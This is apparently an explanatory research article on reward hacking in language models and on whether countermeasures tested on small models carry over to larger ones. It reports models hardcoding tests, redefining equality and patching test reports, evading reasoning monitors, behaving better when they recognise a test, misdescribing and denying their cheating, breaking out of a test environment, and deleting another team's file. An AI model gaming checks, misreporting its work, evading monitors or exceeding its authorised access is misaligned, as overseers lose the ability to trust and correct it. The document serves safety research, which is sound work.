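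The kind of hack also matters. In one SimHack environment, the model could pass by satisfying only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that passed this way were just incorrect, and far fewer were clearly hardcoded, but hardcoding later became the most common type. This fits EleutherAI's finding that the trend in deliberate hacks was informative even while most hacks looked accidental.

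SimHack uses records of earlier runs to simulate how hacking would develop under new training settings. Its forecasts of when hacking would take over were typically off by 11%, compared with 24% for forecasts based on five real runs with the new settings. But the simulation cannot start from a hack probability of zero, because hacking would then never increase. Where the untrained model never hacked on a problem, SimHack uses a small positive probability instead, so a forecast for a model with no observed hacks depends partly on the number chosen.

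## Carrying a result from a weaker model to a stronger one

Suppose a small model hacks in 20% of attempts without a countermeasure and in 2% with it. There was hacking to prevent, and the countermeasure prevented nine tenths of it. Strictly, this result covers only the exploits that this model used, on these tasks, after this much training. Developers usually want to know whether the countermeasure would also work on a larger model, but the experiment alone can't show this, because a larger model may find exploits that the small one never tried.

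### What the extension assumes

If every hack counts under exactly one exploit, a model's hack rate with a countermeasure is a sum over exploits:

treated hack rate = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + u₃r₃ + …

For each exploit, u is the unmitigated hack rate and r is the share of those hacks that remains with the countermeasure. A test on a small model measures r for the exploits that the small model uses. For an exploit it never uses, both rates are zero, so r would be zero divided by zero. To predict the treated hack rate of a larger model, researchers need that model's own values of u, and they usually also assume that:

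- the countermeasure works on exploits that only the larger model uses;
- a monitor catches the larger model's hacks as often as the small model's;
- the larger model responds to instructions and penalties as the small one did;
- the larger model doesn't switch to another exploit when the countermeasure blocks its usual one.

All four assumptions can fail. Read-only tests, for instance, stop a model that edits test files but not one that redefines equality. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitors better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this and the other main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

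*Every Model Cheats* bears on the last two assumptions because it applied the same countermeasure to 22 models. Each model attempted 23 hacking challenges under three prompts: an ordinary one, one that told it to solve the challenge legitimately without searching the internet for the solution, and a stricter one that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. The overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under the strictest. But eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more than they had under the ordinary one, though with only 23 attempts per model and prompt, some of those increases may be chance. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the system that ran the evaluation.

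Tests on a weaker model can also underestimate how well a countermeasure would work on a stronger one. The penalties in *Countdown-Code* worked only if the model produced some honest solutions. A larger model solves more puzzles, so the same penalty might work better on it than on the small one.

### Testing at several sizes

Researchers can test these assumptions by repeating the experiment on several sizes of model from one family, with the same tasks and training. They should include exploits that range from easy to difficult, and measure how often models of each size use each exploit without the countermeasure. They should also leave some exploits out when designing the countermeasure, to find out whether it works on hacks that its developers did not anticipate. They should not judge whether the countermeasure works against an exploit at any model size where the rate without it is already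 at the floor.

In an invented example, a team has a small, a medium and a large model. Its countermeasure is a monitor with penalties. The team built the monitor using examples of an easy exploit, the early exit, and a difficult one, the patched report. It held out the always-equal object, an exploit of intermediate difficulty. If it had held out the most difficult exploit instead and the monitor had missed it, the team could not have told whether the monitor failed because the exploit was new or because it was sophisticated.

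For each size, the team does five training runs with the monitor and five without, thirty in all, and samples 400 attempts from each trained model, or 2,000 per condition. By the usual sample-size formula, that is enough to reliably detect a halving of the hack rate only if the unmitigated rate is at least about 2.3%, so the team decides in advance to draw no conclusion below that. The formula treats attempts as independent, so a real study would need a higher cutoff. The table gives the invented hack rates without and with the monitor.

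| Exploit | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early exit | 20% → 2% | 30% → 3% | 15% → 3% |
| Always-equal object (held out) | 0% → 0%, no verdict | 10% → 6% | 25% → 30% |
| Patched report | 0% → 0%, no verdict | 0.1% → 0%, no verdict | 20% → 4% |
| All hacks | 20% → 2% | 40.1% → 9% | 60% → 37% |

The monitor removed 90% of the hacking in the small model, 78% in the medium one and 38% in the large one. Without the monitor, the large model's hacking rate was 60%. If the team had tested only the small model and assumed the same 90% reduction in the large one, it would have predicted a rate of 6% with the monitor, but the actual rate was 37%.

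A more careful prediction from the small model would have been much less precise. The small model's result applies only to the early exit, which accounts for 15 of the large model's 60 percentage points. If the countermeasure leaves a tenth of that, 1.5 points remain. The other 45 points might vanish or remain in full, so the treated rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 46.5%. The team can calculate this range from an untreated run of the large model, without a treated one, and can also see that its small-model test covered a quarter of the large model's hacking.

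Including the medium model's results narrows the range to between 16.5% and 36.5%, but the real figure is slightly above it. One reason is that the large model used the always-equal object more often with the monitor than without it, presumably because the monitor was penalising the other two exploits. To separate this switching from the monitor's failure to detect the held-out exploit, the team could train more copies of the model, with and without the monitor, in an environment where the always-equal object is the only exploit that works.

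Even this design cannot show for certain how a model larger than the largest one tested will behave. Pan and colleagues found that behaviour changed suddenly at particular network sizes, and three sizes could all lie on the same side of such a change.

### What to report

It would be cheaper to collect published hack rates for models of different sizes and look for a trend. In their survey of AI evaluation, Ulurmak and Kurban decline to infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompting, architecture and the tasks they received. They list what a defensible report on reward hacking should state:

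- the unit of analysis, for example an attempt, a task or a training run;
- whether the model had the opportunity to inspect the tests or the scoring code;
- the number of independent runs;
- the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit;
- whether the behaviour persists when the loophole is closed.

The second item is relevant to floor effects because a model that can't see the scoring code is less likely to notice a flaw in it. A study of a countermeasure would also have to report how often each exploit occurs without the countermeasure, which isn't on the list.

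Ulurmak and Kurban also advise against pooling different mechanisms, such as fooling a learned grader and tampering with the test environment, into a single rate. In the invented example, the large model's overall reduction of 38% hides reductions of 80% for two exploits and an increase for the third.

Two kinds of test have been recommended for defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). One uses attacks that played no part in the defence's design, and the other uses new attacks adapted to the defence once it is in place. In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent of an adaptive attack is to keep training the model long enough with the countermeasure in place, since training will reinforce any behaviour that still earns the reward.

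### Low hack rates in the strongest models

Testing on the strongest available model avoids the problem of a capability threshold, but such models now often have low hack rates for other reasons. On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a reward hacking benchmark with results for 20 models. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The rates below are averages over the scenarios, and some come from InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

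| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported the results and asked whether this was the end of reward hacking. The results are good evidence that some leading models cheat much less than others on the same tasks, but weaker evidence about any particular exploit. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If a model doesn't cheat in any of the five repeats of a variant, its true cheating rate on that variant could still be as high as 45%.

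Gray Swan also counts failures other than exploiting a flawed score. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That failure is serious, but a countermeasure aimed at test harnesses would probably not affect it.

A given model's cheating rate depends heavily on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs here, 11% in CheatBench, and about 30% on an unfinished benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). A team testing a countermeasure on Opus 5.5 would have about seven times as much cheating to prevent on the unfinished benchmark as here.

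One possible reason for a low hacking rate is that the tasks are easy to complete honestly. Gray Swan describes its scenarios as ordinary tasks, and all the models Thaman tested hacked more on harder tasks.

Developers may also have trained the model against the behaviour in question. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

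Independent tests of the same model were much less reassuring. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models simulated cybersecurity evaluations with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The two results are compatible because the tests used different scenarios, but a reader of the first alone might have concluded that the newer model stays within its limits. In September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

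Whether a model cheats can depend as much on the agents it works with as on its task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

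A low rate of reward hacking in an agent working alone therefore doesn't predict its rate in a team. Researchers can also avoid the floor effect by showing a strong model a teammate's hack and testing whether the countermeasure stops the model from copying it. This is a form of seeding, so it would not measure how often the model finds exploits by itself.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also have a low hack rate because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given.

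Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI found more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. This evidence doesn't establish Mowshowitz's conclusion that future versions will always recognise when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. Awareness also doesn't by itself make a low cheating rate misleading, because a model might recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway.

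To show that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes too. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one such experiment. When researchers removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated, it behaved covertly more often.

peralice tried something similar with cheating, by adding one line to the start of a prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it only went from 57% to 53%. The post describes a couple of days' work, the comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, a gap of 27 percentage points is hard to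 ignore.

The added line didn't forbid anything. If a team had instead added an instruction not to hack, and cheating had fallen by the same amount, the instruction might have worked only by revealing that this was a test. It might then do little in ordinary use, though the team would naturally have credited the prohibition. A prompt that mentions a test without prohibiting anything is a useful control. The effect of mentioning a test would have been almost undetectable on Fable 5.1, so researchers who checked for it on that older model could have wrongly ruled it out for the newer one.

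Fable 5.2's low rates nearly misled peralice in a second way. On the unfinished benchmark, the model cheated in close to 0% of attempts in almost every environment. The few flagged cases first looked like grader errors, but on closer inspection the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. It also cheated on a separate task that had an exploitable flaw but was not designed as a trap. Asking models about their conduct is not a dependable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AI Security Institute test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

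Anthropic warns that evaluation awareness can make models look safer than they are. It has made its simulated scenarios more realistic by looking for cases where models stated in their reasoning that they were being tested. This method can't detect a model that recognises the test without saying so in its reasoning.

### Measuring a preference for the grader

Another approach measures reward-seeking without giving the model anything to exploit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models on synthetic documents that changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

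Changing only the model's belief about what its grader prefers would give an ambiguous result. If a model learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, to ordinary loops, and then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore teach the model that the grader wants one thing and that its users or developers want another, so that its behavior shows whose wishes it follows.

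They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones.

A capable coding model can write either a loop or a list comprehension, so this measurement shouldn't hit a floor merely because a weaker model can't find an exploit. But the result suggests that more reinforcement learning can strengthen the motive for hacking as well as the ability. If so, a countermeasure that works on an early version of a model may not work on a later one, even if both can find the same exploits.

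A preference for the grader is not the same as reward hacking, since a model can please its grader by doing good work. A model could also have this preference and still rarely cheat in a test. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs in Gray Swan's test, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user meant. This judgment is one writer's impression.

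### What small models are good for

Experiments on small models are still useful, mainly because researchers can repeat them. Exposing an unreliable countermeasure takes many training runs, which are feasible with a 4-billion-parameter model but hardly ever with a leading one. With small open models, researchers can also inspect the model's internal activations and control the whole history of an experiment, including whether the model has already been trained against hacking.

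Tests on weaker models also reveal a countermeasure's side effects, even in models that never hack. If a countermeasure stops a small model from solving problems honestly, as the strict prohibition in *Countdown-Code* did, developers have good reason to look for the same damage in a larger one.

Small models are most useful for showing that a countermeasure doesn't work. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that penalties prevent reward hacking in general, and Ward and colleagues found one in a model with only 135 million parameters. Penalties failed in the same way on Qwen3-8B, which is about 60 times larger. The failure carried over because it came from a gap in the monitor, and a more capable model is unlikely to be worse at finding such a gap.

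Failures caused by a small model's limits are weaker evidence about how a larger model will behave. A small model may ignore an instruction because it can't keep track of a long prompt, while a larger one would follow it. Before abandoning the instruction, researchers should check whether the small model follows other instructions of similar length and difficulty, and test the instruction on the next larger model.
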